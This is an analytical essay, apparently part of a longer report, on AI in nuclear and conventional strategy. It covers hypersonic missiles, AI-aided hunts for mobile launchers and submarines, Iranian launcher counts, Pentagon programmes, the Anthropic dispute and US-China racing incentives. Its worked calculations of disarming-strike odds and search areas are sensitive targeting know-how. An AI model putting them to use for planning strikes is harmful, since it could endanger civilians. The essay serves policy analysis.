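
Nobody outside the programme can yet say how well the missile works. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's testers did not expect to have enough data to judge it until early 2027. Commanders were apparently willing to use it anyway. According to Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery "Ready To Go"* (2026), U.S. Central Command asked in the spring to send the unfinished battery to the Middle East for possible use against Iran.

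The Navy is further behind. Military Times' *US Navy 2 years behind on hypersonic missile installation on Zumwalt destroyers* (2026) reports government auditors' finding that flight tests planned for 2025 had slipped to 2027. In 2020 the Navy expected the programme to cost $31 billion for 262 missiles, or about $118 million per missile. It now expects the programme to cost $41 billion for 224, or about $183 million per missile. The factory can make six or seven a year, so at the current rate the Navy's order alone would take more than 30 years.

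Dark Eagle also falls well short of the global range envisioned for prompt global strike. Its reported range is 1,725 miles, though The War Zone quotes Lozano as saying 3,500 kilometres, or about 2,200 miles. He said it could reach mainland China from Guam and Moscow from London. It therefore needs the forward bases that prompt global strike was meant to do without, and those bases would be obvious targets early in a war. A battery carries at most eight missiles, and its commander might want to fire them before an enemy could destroy them.

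### Why the money came back

Congress refused the conventional Trident but later pressed the Pentagon to build hypersonic weapons faster. Budget requests for these weapons rose from $181.3 million in 2017 to $3.2 billion in 2021, although the later figure covers more programmes. The main reason for the push was that Russia and China were developing such weapons. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that erasing the American disadvantage was among his "very highest priorities". Planners also wanted to use hypersonic weapons to destroy Russian and Chinese air defences early in a war, so the intended use widened from rare emergencies to ordinary operations in a regional war.

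Rivalry was enough to produce this demand without AI. If the Pentagon now justifies more hypersonic missiles by citing software that finds targets, it will be adding a reason for a programme it already wanted. Anyone arguing that AI is the cause would have to show that the software changed the number of missiles, where the Army put them or when commanders planned to fire them.

The refusal is still encouraging. Congress held to it in two successive budgets on the argument that a conventional missile looked too much like a nuclear one, without a treaty to enforce or an accident to react to. It may have helped that the weapon was for a "niche" mission and that no rival had an equivalent. Once Russia and China seemed to be ahead, the objection that fast missiles leave an enemy too little time to think carried much less weight, although analysts still made it.

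AI could affect whether governments use these weapons more than whether they buy them. Hayden's requirement for convincing intelligence was a practical limit on prompt strikes, because a president with a fast missile but only a vague location for the target has little reason to fire. Software that finds mobile launchers would loosen that limit. It would also increase the need for someone to check the intelligence in the short time before the target moved.

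## Using AI to find mobile missiles and submarines

Several nuclear powers rely on hidden launchers for their second-strike capability, because even a missile that arrives within minutes is of little use against a launcher nobody can find. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, points out that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. An attacker who wants to disarm a rival has to find nearly all of them, because even a few surviving weapons could be catastrophic.

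Governments can also protect missiles by putting them in concrete silos or by building many of them, but both methods work less well than they did. Daryl Press and Keir Lieber, who summarised their research in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimated in 2017 that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 90 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from 9 per cent in 1985. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War. Governments therefore depend more on missiles carried by trucks and submarines. If AI could find those missiles, both thresholds in the earlier model would fall.

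### How software could find a launcher

A launcher is a truck up to 20 metres long, in a country that may have hundreds of thousands of trucks. Radar satellites can look for it at night and through cloud, aircraft can pick up its radio signals, and ground sensors can detect the vibration of a heavy vehicle. Press thinks the growth in computing power may be the most important change, because AI can sort this data and pick out hidden or moving targets. Drones that circle for days also record where launchers usually go and when. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that computer vision and data analysis, combined with drones and precise weapons, are making the hunt "faster, cheaper, and better".

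An invented example shows why militaries hunting for missile launchers want several kinds of sensor. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 100,000 ordinary trucks. Software that recognises 95 per cent of launchers, and mistakes 1 per cent of trucks for launchers, would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so more than nine in ten flagged vehicles would be trucks. If a second sensor were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, both sensors would flag about 90 of the launchers and only 10 trucks. The attacker would have far fewer false targets but would miss about ten launchers instead of five.

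### How good an attack would have to be

Suppose an attack targets 100 launchers and has a chance k of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is k^100.

| k | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker could destroy 95 of 100 launchers, an extremely good result in most wars, and still lose several cities. The last few percentage points are also hard to gain because k, the chance of destroying a given launcher, depends on several steps. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance at each step of finding a launcher, reaching it in time and killing it, k is only 0.97 and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 5 per cent.

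Small arsenals are much more exposed. Against ten launchers, k = 0.95 gives a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. Missile defences would help the attacker too, since Press expects them to "mop up" some of the survivors. If each launcher carries one missile and the defences stop four missiles in five, an attack against 100 launchers with k = 0.95 has the same 37 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation as one with k = 0.99 and no defences.

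Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the software recognises every launcher and a 5 per cent chance that the defender has found a way to fool it completely. On average five launchers survive, as before, but the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. Uneven hiding places instead reduce the chance of total success. If the attacker is certain to hit 90 launchers and has a 50 per cent chance against each of the other ten, the average is again five survivors, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.1 per cent. A planner could not easily tell which case applied, since nobody can rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy.

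### What a few minutes are worth

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 60 km/h. If a weapon arrives 30 minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If software helps to cut the delay to 15 minutes, the radius falls to 15 kilometres and the area to about 700 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least 36 warheads to cover the larger circle and nine to cover the smaller one.

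This is the most direct way AI target-finding could create demand for fast-acting capabilities. A military with good target-finding software gains a lot from placing weapons nearby and getting approval to strike in advance. Human checking makes the target harder to hit, because an extra five minutes would enlarge the area it could reach in 15 minutes by almost 80 per cent.

The search area is a circle only on open ground. If the launcher is confined to one road, it can only go forward or back, so halving the delay only halves the length of road to search. In mountains, it may not get 30 kilometres away. Both constraints help the attacker, while tunnels, forests and bridges help the defender because the launcher can stop there out of sight. If a drone keeps the launcher in sight throughout, there is no area to search.

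### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The best-known hunt for mobile missiles, in the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from trucks that drove out of hiding, fired and left. The American-led coalition had almost complete control of the air. Its aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, could not confirm any of these kills. Most of the targets, and possibly all, seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers.

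Aircrews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to bomb it in only eight cases. In terms of the two calculations, k was close to zero and the circle had grown too large by the time the crews arrived. The patrols may still have been useful, because Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first ten days.

### Counting launchers in Iran

Israel and the United States had much better tools when they attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how Iranian crews prepared their missiles inside tunnels under tens of feet of rock, then drove to a firing site. They could set up and fire in as little as ten minutes at a site they had prepared and trained on, but using a roadside or field could add 30 minutes. Satellites quickly spotted the heat from the launch, and the crew then had to hide the truck before a drone or missile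 reached it.

Iran's air defences had failed, so drones could wait above the tunnels and hit launchers as they emerged. The attackers collapsed some entrances and seem to have left others open so that crews had to use exits they were watching. Iran hid some launchers in barns and thickets and under bridges, but trucks bringing new missiles could reveal their locations.

The published counts of the results vary widely:

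- **June 2025:** In the twelve-day war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, as Atashjameh recounts. Israel later counted about 200 destroyed since that June and dozens more out of action, according to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran’s Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports*.
- **28 February 2026:** Iran had around 470 launchers at the start of the second war, by the Israeli estimate in Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes*.
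- **12 March:** Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds. A week of heavy bombing had hardly changed the total, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026).
- **27 March:** A senior Israeli official claimed more than 335 launchers, or 70 per cent of Iran's launch capacity, as reported by Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*.
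- **Early April:** American intelligence judged that about half of the launchers were intact, a figure that Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues said might include buried ones. Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25 per cent still worked, according to The Soufan Center (2026).
- **After the ceasefire of 8 April:** Iran dug out about 100 launchers within days, and the American estimate rose to roughly 60 per cent.
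- **Early May:** A CIA analysis put the surviving share at about 75 per cent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Other American assessments gave about 70 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

Some of these figures conflict. If 200 launchers were more than half of Iran's force in June 2025, fewer than 200 should have been left, yet Israel counted about 470 the following February. Either Iran rebuilt very quickly or the counts cover different things. Adding the 100 launchers that Iran dug out to half of the 470 gives about 335, or 71 per cent of the February count, which is higher than the April estimate but close to the May estimates.

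Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as destroyed. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea or China, so it often sealed tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance can't be used until somebody clears the rubble. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, called the leaked figures "not accurate" but gave no others. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favoured more strikes, put the loss at about half the launchers.

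Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, warned that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*). Later reports mostly count missiles. In October 2026, Israeli officials said Iran had restored a significant portion of its launchers, but they were unsure how many it could use at once (World Israel News, *Iran has 2,000 ballistic missiles, is working to rebuild terror proxies*, 2026).

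According to the American figures from May, nearly 40 days of bombing permanently removed 25 to 30 per cent of the launchers, or about 120 to 140 out of 470. The highest Israeli figure is 80 per cent, which would still leave 94. Neither is close to k = 0.95. The total barely changed in March, which also suggests that the attackers hit the easy targets early and then faced the well-hidden ones, as in the example with uneven hiding places.

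But the attacks did suppress Iranian fire. The United States said launches fell by almost 90 per cent in the first four days, and the number of ballistic missiles fired at the United Arab Emirates dropped from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on the following Thursday. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argued that an undamaged launcher is "combat ineffective" if its crew cannot carry out its mission, according to Mint's *Iran’s missile power ‘significantly degraded’ and ‘combat ineffective’*. Fear may have kept many crews underground. Suppressing fire is a success in a conventional war, where fewer launches do less damage, but it would not reassure a nuclear attacker much if its rival still fired a few missiles.

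The war was also a poor test of a nuclear first strike. A nuclear attacker would try to hit every target at once and could use far more powerful weapons against tunnels, but Russia or China would not let drones circle over their launchers. The counts also do not separate AI's contribution from that of drones, satellites and spies.

Because some weapons survived, FDD argued in May that new strikes on storage sites and underground bases could reduce the threat "before the regime can rebuild", which is a case for a preventive strike. Destroying most of a force can therefore give the attacker a reason to strike again quickly, before the other side recovers.

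### Lieber and Press against the sceptics

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it increasingly hard for states to hide and protect their nuclear forces, though they say finding mobile launchers is still a major challenge. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on Asian nuclear forces, doubts that this will be enough. In an interview with Inside Science, he asked whether anyone could combine so much sensor data very reliably and deliver it in time to act on it. The defender can also make the data worse. Inflatable decoys and heated dummies add false targets to the images, and jamming can blind a radar or cut the link to a drone.

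A country can also target the software. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could be as useful for deceiving an enemy as for seeing through deception. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, points out that armed forces have an incentive to attack a rival's sensors and spoil the data its AI depends on. For instance, a country might drive dummy launchers along the same roads for years to teach a rival's software the wrong routes.

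Press, who cites Geist, replies that finding faint patterns in noise is what machine learning does, and that more training data will make it harder to fool. He also thinks critics are wrong to judge each sensor alone. A decoy that fools a camera, for example, may not sound like a launcher or send the right radio signals. During the Cold War, the United States watched Soviet forces in peacetime, placed sensors at points they had to pass and practised following them.

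How well AI can find hidden missiles depends largely on whether one trick can fool several sensors at once and whether crews behave in war as they did on exercises. A defender can keep some routes and hiding places unused until a war starts, so the software has no earlier data on them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats hunters and hidden missiles as systems that evolve in response to each other, which makes it doubtful that either side can gain a lasting advantage.

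In 1991 the forces hunting mobile missiles could not confirm a single kill, while even the less favourable estimates for 2026 imply more than 100. This supports Lieber and Press's view that mobile missiles are becoming more vulnerable. But the 2026 campaign required control of the air and took almost six weeks, and a large part of the missile force survived, which supports the sceptics who doubt that a disarming strike is feasible.

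### Why the sea is different

Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Sound bends as temperature, pressure and salinity change, which can keep sound from some areas from reaching a distant microphone. Ships, waves and animals also add noise. AI can search a recording for the faint rhythm of a submarine's machinery, but this helps only if the sound reached the microphone.

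Losing contact is also a bigger setback at sea. A submarine moving at only 10 km/h could be anywhere in about 300 square kilometres after an hour, and in about 180,000 after a day. Software that recognised it in a day-old recording would be of little help in finding it. A force hunting the submarine needs fresh contacts, which require many sensors or a vessel that follows it closely.

Press notes that in some periods of the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often did not know which side had the advantage. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because they could go from a country's safest weapons to its most vulnerable without any sign of the change. He also mentions quantum sensors, which might detect submarines in new ways. Even fairly sceptical experts expect mature versions in about a decade.

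Britain and France each normally keep just one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker who found and destroyed that submarine, along with those in port, would eliminate the country's whole missile submarine force. But a single submarine carries enough warheads to destroy many cities, so failing to find it would be a disaster for the attacker.

### What fear of exposure can lead to

Press writes that even sceptics of AI concede that the owners of hidden forces will have less confidence in them. That may be enough to cause trouble, because the two sides worry about different risks. At k = 0.99 there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives. An attacker would probably consider that far too dangerous, while the defender would see a 37 per cent chance of losing every launcher. Press notes that some scholars think even a small chance of retaliation deters, but that nearly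 all nuclear states have demanded near certainty that their own forces could retaliate.

A government that fears its forces can be tracked also has trouble finding out whether it is right. A submarine commander who notices nobody following him may be safe, or may be followed by someone he cannot detect. The rival could say that its software does not work, but it would say so even if the software did work. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists ways a state might respond, including launch on warning, plans for preemption and giving field commanders authority to use nuclear weapons.

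Dispersal is often the mildest of these responses. Moving launchers out of their garrisons protects them from a strike there, but a rival that sees the missiles moving may conclude that an attack is coming, as governments did when armies mobilised in 1914. Press nonetheless values forces that a government can visibly disperse, such as American bombers, because dispersal protects them and shows the rival how serious the situation has become.

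Dispersed crews are harder to command, and every radio message may help software locate them. A crew that has to stay silent may need its orders in advance. Iran had trained its crews to operate largely autonomously, which fits this argument, although it also had good reason to fear that Israel would kill its commanders. Iran's missiles were not nuclear, but the same arrangement in a nuclear force would let a junior officer start a nuclear war without a fresh order.

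A government that loses confidence that its launchers will stay hidden is under the same pressure to fire early as one with vulnerable silos. It might also act long before a crisis if it expected to lose its hiding places within a few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more broadly in *Against racing to AGI* that states may wage preventive war to stop a rival from acquiring AI as capable as the best human experts in every field.

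These are mostly predictions. China's move toward launch on warning is the closest real example, and accurate missiles and missile defences are enough to explain it. Governments also have slower ways to protect themselves. Press thinks a country can keep a reliable deterrent without launch on warning if it combines hardened missiles with mobile ones. An attacker would then have to solve two different problems, and the time needed to hunt down the mobile missiles might warn the defender that a larger attack was coming.

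A mixed force is expensive, and Lieber and Press expect weaker countries to struggle to afford one. Tunnels may be a cheaper alternative, at least against conventional attack. In Iran, launchers that drove out to fire were in great danger, but about 100 launchers that strikes had trapped underground were back in use within days. A government that trusts its tunnels to protect its missiles has less reason to fire them in the first hour, as long as someone who can order a later launch survives.

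## American and Chinese programmes for faster command

An attacker who finds a mobile launcher still has to get its position to a weapon before the launcher moves, and American forces have often been slow at this. Their satellites, drones and radars produce data in formats that are hard to combine. Analysts have had to collect printouts from separate terminals and transfer target data by hand from one system to the next.

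Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. The plan is now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Joint" refers to the American services working together, "combined" to their allies, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and computer networks. If a Navy aircraft spots a launcher that only an Army battery can reach in time, the network is meant to pass the position straight to the battery. The Pentagon's AI office describes CJADC2 as "not a single system, but a series of interconnected capabilities", according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS.

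The plan has gone badly for much of its history. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. The services were duplicating each other's work, rules restricted data sharing, and officials knew little about what past experiments had taught. Chinese planners could read the report too, but a cautious planner would probably still prepare for the network the Pentagon wanted, since it might be working by the time a war came.

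In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System, targeting software that American commands already used widely, become a permanent programme with its own budget line. He wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the "cornerstone" of CJADC2. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

### The memorandum of January 2026

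Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out his AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January, published by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", concluded that "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant something looser, but he was clearly asking his staff to accept more mistakes to get the software sooner. He didn't estimate either risk.

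The orders are much more specific than the argument for them:

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | The services hand over catalogues of their data, and each service chief and major commander names a leader for AI |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
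| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" to use when buying models |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Seven leading projects give their first demonstrations |
| 30 days after public release | The newest commercial models are available to the armed forces |

One of the seven projects, Agent Network, concerns command directly. It develops AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant would change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but Hegseth did not explain what "dynamic pressure" means.

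Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He lists testing and certification among the things that block progress. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters that the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

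Some of these barriers should probably be removed, and the government's own auditors had complained about restrictive data rules. But commanders need testing to learn how often the software is wrong. The AI office will rank projects by "speed and impact" and report monthly on how fast they deploy, but the memorandum sets no measure of how often they make errors. A project manager judged this way has little to gain from a slow test that finds a fault.

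Speed in the memorandum mostly refers to adoption, meaning how soon a unit gets new software and how often engineers update it. An army could adopt software quickly and still give its commanders hours to think. However, Hegseth blurs the difference between fast adoption and fast operations by also asking for a measure of "operational cycle-time", presumably the time a military task takes from start to finish.

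### The dispute with Anthropic

The order about contracts led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude was the first advanced commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven's language features relied on it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in a court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

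Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The designation also bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

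Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, as quoted in Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, was that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei accepted that the military should make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not give Anthropic a say in particular operations.

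The government argued that the limits could leave it unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will refuse to do, and voters can't remove a company's executives.

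The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about what the limits were. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, complained in November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two bans in Anthropic's petition. He may have meant an earlier version of the terms, or the two sides may read the same terms differently.

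The courts have split as well, because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work, as the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions.

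On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The court had not yet decided, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

Both sides relied on the models' unpredictability. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the May hearing, two of the judges treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon drop Claude, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That argument would apply to any other company's model too.

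A single company's refusal does not seem to slow the armed forces for long. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreements to supply AI for classified systems. Google had left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Contract limits could restrain the Pentagon only if most of the leading suppliers insisted on them, and each supplier would know that a competitor could win the contract by agreeing to work without them.

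### China's "intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation as three overlapping tasks. Mechanisation gave them engines and armour, "informatisation" gives them digital networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) dates the official adoption of intelligentisation to 2020, as part of Xi Jinping's goal of modernising the PLA by 2035. China had already announced in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon".

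In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writings, the American analyst Elsa Kania found that some PLA thinkers predicted combat would eventually move too fast for human minds to follow. An army that believed this would have to give machines more authority or expect to lose to an army that had done so.

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian companies and universities contribute to military work. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with state security agencies when asked, so a Chinese supplier would find it much harder to refuse as Anthropic did.

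Chinese ideas about attacking command systems are older than this interest in AI. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom based on PLA publications, explains them. PLA writers see modern war as a contest between networks of sensors, commanders and weapons, won by the side that paralyses the other's network. They propose attacking the flow of information, important parts such as command posts and radars, and the structure connecting those parts. They also propose trying to disrupt the timing of the enemy's operations, so that its forces can no longer find a target, decide on a strike and carry it out in the right order.

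AI could help with this by identifying the few links the enemy depends on most, but it could also make the attack more dangerous. Since many conventional networks feed into NC3, a Chinese strike meant to slow American bombers might also damage nuclear warning systems. American leaders would then have lost part of their nuclear system without knowing whether China intended it, which is the problem Posen described on the northern flank.

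China's official policy is not to attack unless attacked. The 2001 edition of the PLA textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* weakens that assurance by distinguishing a political "first shot" from a tactical one. If the PLA judges that another party has already violated China's sovereignty, Chinese forces may fire first and still count themselves as defending. This allows a first strike, but the distinction predates the PLA's planning for intelligentised warfare by years, so AI can't be the reason for it.

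Some Chinese experts doubt that the PLA is ready for military AI. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that defence specialists worried about poor data, weak networks and AI that commanders could not trust. American auditors had similar complaints about CJADC2.

Others worry about escalation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he wants both governments to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that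 military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation.

A diplomat's warning also helps China look responsible, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA will do. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing the strikes on Iran. A Chinese general could use the same example to argue for a larger AI budget.

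### Two payoff tables for the race

Whether rivals have to speed up depends on what each gains from it. Suppose each government can be slow, leaving people enough time to check before acting, or fast, acting sooner with less checking. Higher scores are better, and the American score comes first. In the first table, each government scores higher by being fast, whatever its rival does.

| | China slow | China fast |
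|---|---|---|
| **United States slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by being fast whatever China does, getting 4 instead of 3 if China is slow and 2 instead of 1 if China is fast. China faces the same choice, so both speed up and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay slow does little good, because each side would gain by breaking it.

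Restraint is still possible if the two governments play this game repeatedly and can see each other's last move. A government that speeds up gains one point at first, but if its rival then speeds up too, it loses one point in every later round.

In the second table, a government that is fast while its rival is slow gets only 3, perhaps because its software causes accidents or because it has frightened a rival that was not a threat.

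| | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now prefers to match the other's speed, so both could end up slow or both fast, depending on what they expect of each other. With these scores, a government does better by being slow if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be slow. If being slow against a fast rival meant losing almost at once, so that the score of 1 fell to 0, that threshold would rise to two-thirds.

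Hegseth writes as if the first table were correct, since he mentions no case in which the United States would do better by waiting. Donald Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to stay ahead. These statements show what the leaders believe, or want others to think they believe, but not that the scores are right. A government that wrongly believes it is in the first game will speed up even if its rival was willing to stay slow.

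The United States and China could both have reason to speed up some military systems but not others. A faster way of finding ships might help whichever side has it, whatever the other does, while neither side gains much from a nuclear command system that leaves no time to check its output. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that both leaned towards this view of nuclear command.

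Even then, assurance is hard to provide, because neither side can inspect the other's software or see how long its commanders will wait. Jiang proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI, but Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China expert at Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials will not talk to the United States until their leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. Two automated systems could do each other a great deal of damage in that time.

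### Fear of losing quickly

Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons, that speed is dangerous. A government that expects to lose a war within hours can't plan to absorb the first blow and then decide what to do, so it has a reason to escalate early or attack before the enemy's faster forces can act, even if the enemy isn't planning an attack.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also sets out the opposing view. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The difficulty of proving AI safe has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Commanders who don't trust their software may therefore be less willing to start a war that depends on it.

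The earlier model can show how much this caution might matter. Suppose a side that strikes first loses 30 if the AI guiding the attack works and 90 if it fails, while a side that is struck first loses 100. If the AI is certain to work, striking first is better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 0.3. If it works only half the time, the average loss from striking first is 60 and the threshold rises to 0.6.

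Unreliable AI makes commanders cautious about attacking, but it also makes them more afraid of being attacked, because their government may rely on AI for its defence too. If the risk of that defence failing raises the loss from being struck first from 100 to 150, the threshold falls back to 0.4.

The decision depends on how reliable commanders think the software is. A commander who believes it always works will be willing to attack at 0.3, even if it really works half the time and he should wait until 0.6. Horowitz warns about this early overconfidence.

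Testing is the obvious way to correct it, so the January memorandum weakens the more reassuring view. Horowitz suggests that cautious officers may clash with political leaders who want AI adopted quickly because they expect wars to be fought at machine speed. Hegseth has given those leaders a board that can waive testing rules. Some officers will probably still distrust software they have not seen tested, but they will have less evidence to persuade others.

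### Striking first or only deciding faster

Hegseth's public text doesn't instruct forces to strike first or mention nuclear weapons or launch on warning, but it refers to a classified annex, so the public text alone can't rule these out. It clearly supports the narrower claim about fast-acting capabilities. Hegseth is buying command systems that would help American forces act within minutes or hours, and he gives competition as the reason. AI made this goal more achievable, but the Pentagon was already trying to connect sensors to missiles in 1978 with Assault Breaker.

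The PLA writings come closer to recommending early attack, since paralysing an enemy's network is most useful before the enemy has used it. But they mostly concern how to win a war that a political leader has already decided to fight, so they are closer to operational preemption than to a plan for starting a war.

The danger may come more from how the two programmes interact than from either alone. CJADC2 speeds up American forces by making them depend on a network, and the PLA plans to attack networks. Suppose an American force can strike ten targets an hour with its network and two without it. If its commander expects to lose the network in the first hour of a war, he has a strong reason to strike while it still works. The Chinese commander knows this, so he has a reason to attack the network sooner.

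The better the network survives damage, the weaker these incentives are. If the force could still strike eight targets per hour after a Chinese attack, the American commander would have much less reason to hurry, and the Chinese commander would gain much less by going first. The Pentagon's description of CJADC2 as many connected capabilities allows for a network this resilient, and Hegseth's requirement for replaceable parts might help. But it would need spare links and a lot of testing, and a manager whose project the AI office ranks by speed will be tempted to postpone both.

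## AI targeting in the wars against Iran, 2025 and 2026

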